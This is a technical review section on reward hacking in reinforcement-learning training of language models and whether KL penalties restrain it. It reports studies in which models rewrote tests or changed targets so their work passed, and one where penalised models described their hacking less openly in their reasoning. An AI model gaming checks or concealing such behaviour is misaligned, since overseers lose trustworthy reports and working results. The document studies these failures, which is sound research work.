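In separate mathematics runs with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, CFPO mainly improved stability. When trained with 16 passes over each batch, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 8.0% of MATH-500 problems with GRPO and 55.8% with CFPO. With fewer passes, the two methods usually performed similarly, but CFPO did worse on GSM8K for some pretrained models. These models often left answers unfinished or wrote them in the wrong language.

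### Less time on a reward that can be hacked

To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used the preference reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this stage kept most settings from the first and names a lower sampling temperature as the main change. The KL coefficient was therefore probably still 0.001 and the clip ratio 10, with the reference model reset every 400 steps. If DeepSeek counted those steps from the start of the stage, a reset fell at step 1,600, after the policy had trained on the preference reward for 300 steps. From then on, the penalty would have kept the policy close to a reference that included any reward hacking learned in those 300 steps.

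The reward model had some protection against hacking. For its training data, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, to reduce the bias that produces verbosity. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. DeepSeek still observed hacking. It avoided neural reward models for mathematics, code and logic, citing their vulnerability to hacking in large-scale training and the cost of retraining them.

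No comparison run used a stronger penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have allowed longer training. Stopping early is a crude limit on drift, but it doesn't depend on clipping, resets or a KL penalty.

### A penalty preserves the initial mix of hacks and solutions

The experiments so far compare how often a policy hacks before and after training. A KL penalty's effect is easier to predict for the share of rewarded responses that are wrong, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls the hack fraction. Its Proposition 1 states that, for any β above zero, each prompt has the same hack fraction at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective as it had under the initial model. This follows from the first section's result that equally rewarded responses keep their ratio of probabilities. If one in eight of the initial model's accepted answers to a prompt is wrong, one in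 eight is still wrong at the optimum, however much the pass rate has improved.

Real training departs from this optimum. Li and colleagues studied how it departs in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their transformer had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied single digits, with 64 possible problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer from 1 to 64, while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed. The initial model had a hack fraction of about 13%.

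In the main runs, which used the Adam optimiser with neither clipping nor a KL penalty, the final hack fraction was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted error and 16% when all problems shared one. The shared-error figure ranged from 2% to 56% across ten seeds, but tripling the learning rate increased hacking in every seed. With GRPO on sampled responses, the hack fraction fell by 10 percentage points with separate errors and rose by 66 with a shared error. With plain gradient steps and a shared error, the hack fraction reached 100% and true accuracy fell to zero.

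This happens because all problems share the model's parameters. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others, and punishing it makes it less likely. If an error is rewarded on only one problem, updates from the other 63 counteract it, but no updates do so if it is rewarded on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, hacking hardly depended on how widely the error was shared. This adds to the earlier point about consistent reward errors, since correct rewards on other problems can cancel a local error.

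A strong KL penalty also removes that cancellation. With a separate error for each problem, β = 0.3 raised the hack fraction from 2.5% back to its initial 13% and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. About two-thirds of the loss comes from the restored hacks, since a policy with a 13% hack fraction can be right at most 87% of the time, even if it passes every check. The rest presumably comes from answers that the checker rejects, which the policy also keeps giving under such a strong penalty.

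The same pull would help when the same error passes on every problem, because training would then head towards a hack fraction of 13% instead of 100%. The penalty's value therefore depends on whether the initial model's mix of hacks and honest solutions is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty, which developers often can't know in advance.

Repairing the checker was better than either choice, provided the repair removed the right errors. In another experiment, the checker accepted one shared error and one separate error on each problem. Removing the shared error eliminated as many accepted errors as removing all the separate ones, but it left true accuracy 8 points higher, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate.

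The setting is too artificial for the figures to be carried over to language models. Li and colleagues planted the errors in the initial model, an answer is only two digits long, and at the highest learning rates even the separate errors became more common. The proposition should still apply to language models, because it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### One percent of hacks in the fine-tuning data

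*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a task with an easy exploit. The model must combine several given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and gets the reward if the test passes. It can therefore get the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target. A separate check against the original puzzle measures whether the model solved it.

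Two of eight models learned to hack when trained with GRPO without prior fine-tuning on examples. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained unprompted hacks. Hacking was close to zero after fine-tuning but rose quickly in several models during reinforcement learning, ending above 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning.

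The type of hack also followed the fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to make it pass, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target to a number it could reach.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the contaminated examples before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hardly hacked during the same reinforcement learning, and its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest in their comparison. Subtracting reward for detected tampering also worked reasonably well. A strict instruction not to tamper also kept hacking low, but the true success rate fell to zero.

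The paper's training settings list neither a KL coefficient nor a clip limit, so the experiment can't test either mechanism. It is still relevant to what a KL penalty could achieve, because the fine-tuned model would normally be the reference. If that model hacked in 1.2% of its responses, like its training data, reaching 96% would take a KL divergence of about 4.1 nats. Starting from 0.01%, it would take 8.7 nats. Slightly contaminated data can therefore halve the divergence that a penalty has to act on. On-policy training tends to stop at the nearest policy that passes, but this doesn't help either, because for hard puzzles that policy may now be one that rewrites the test.

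Li and colleagues suggest that the exploit in Countdown-Code spread so readily because rewriting the test works on every puzzle, and so is equivalent to an error that all problems share. They haven't tested this explanation on language models, but it fits the contrast between models whose checker has one general weakness and those whose checker has many unrelated ones.

### Hacking with and without a weak penalty

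In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Preliminary investigation*, the most direct test of a KL penalty alongside a recent recipe. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5, on programming problems that they initially solved less than 2% of the time. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them. The models earned reward for passing the tests and for putting their reasoning inside the required tags.

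The runs used DAPO's objective, either without a KL penalty, as in the original recipe, or with a penalty of β = 0.02. The models learned to hack in both versions. Those trained with the penalty also tended to describe the hacking less openly in their reasoning, so a penalty can make oversight harder even where it doesn't prevent the behaviour.

This was close to the worst case for a penalty. Honest solutions were rare, all three exploits worked on every problem, and the prompt made them easy to find. A successful hack earned 4 points, so the (reward range)/β limit is 200 nats, ignoring the formatting reward and DAPO's normalisation of the advantages. The penalty contributed only about 2% to 3% of the loss. The result is good evidence that a weak penalty doesn't stop a model from adopting an accessible exploit, but we can't conclude much from it about penalties in general.

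### How strong a penalty has to be

In several of these experiments, then, a policy hacked despite a KL penalty towards the initial model. It would be unfair to count this against the penalty as such, just as it would be unfair to credit clipping with success when a weak penalty fails too. The useful comparison is with a penalty strong enough to bind, and the optimal-policy formula from the first section shows how strong that is. Suppose an exploit has initial probability p, gains a reward R, and has no rewarded competitor. To keep its probability at the optimum below q, the coefficient must satisfy

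β ≥ R / ln( q(1−p) / (p(1−q)) )

For a reward of 1, this gives:

| Initial probability of the exploit | Highest acceptable probability | Smallest β |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1% | 0.06 |
| One in ten thousand | 1% | 0.22 |
| One in a hundred | 5% | 0.61 |

The coefficients in the experiments were mostly far smaller relative to the reward at stake:

| Experiment | Clipping | β | Reward from the hack | β divided by that reward | Hacking with the penalty |
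|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, programming | DAPO objective | 0.02 | 4 | 0.005 | learned |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K judge, 1.5B | idle | 0.05 | up to 2 | at least 0.025 | mostly prevented |
| Li and colleagues, multiplication, separate errors | none | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | held at the initial share |

CFPO's runs don't fit in this table because their learned reward has no fixed range, but their coefficient of 0.0001 was almost certainly too small to restrain the policy. The GSM8K run is the exception, because its penalty helped even though it was probably weaker than the formula requires. If the hack earned the full 2 points, the penalty had about a ninth of the strength needed against an exploit with an initial probability of one in ten thousand. The formula describes where the objective leads if training continues, but a weak penalty can evidently delay hacking, and in a short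 run that delay may be enough.

A binding penalty also limits honest solutions, in the same way as exploits that earn the same reward. With β = 0.22, an honest solution that starts at a probability of 0.01% would also be held to 1%. One that starts at 2%, about the upper end for UK AISI's problems, could rise to 67%, and one that starts at 10% could rise to 92%. Strong penalties are therefore most practical where the initial model already solves the task fairly often and the exploit is much rarer. They are least practical on very hard problems, where developers have the most to gain from reinforcement learning and the exploit may be the only response that passes.

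None of the language-model experiments here compares such a KL penalty with clipping, clip-higher or entropy control on tasks with exploitable tests. The closest precedent is Cohen and colleagues' chat agent, which learned nothing once β was large enough to restrain it. A fair comparison would need moderately difficult problems, a known exploit and values of β up to a few tenths of the reward, with the initial model kept as the reference throughout.
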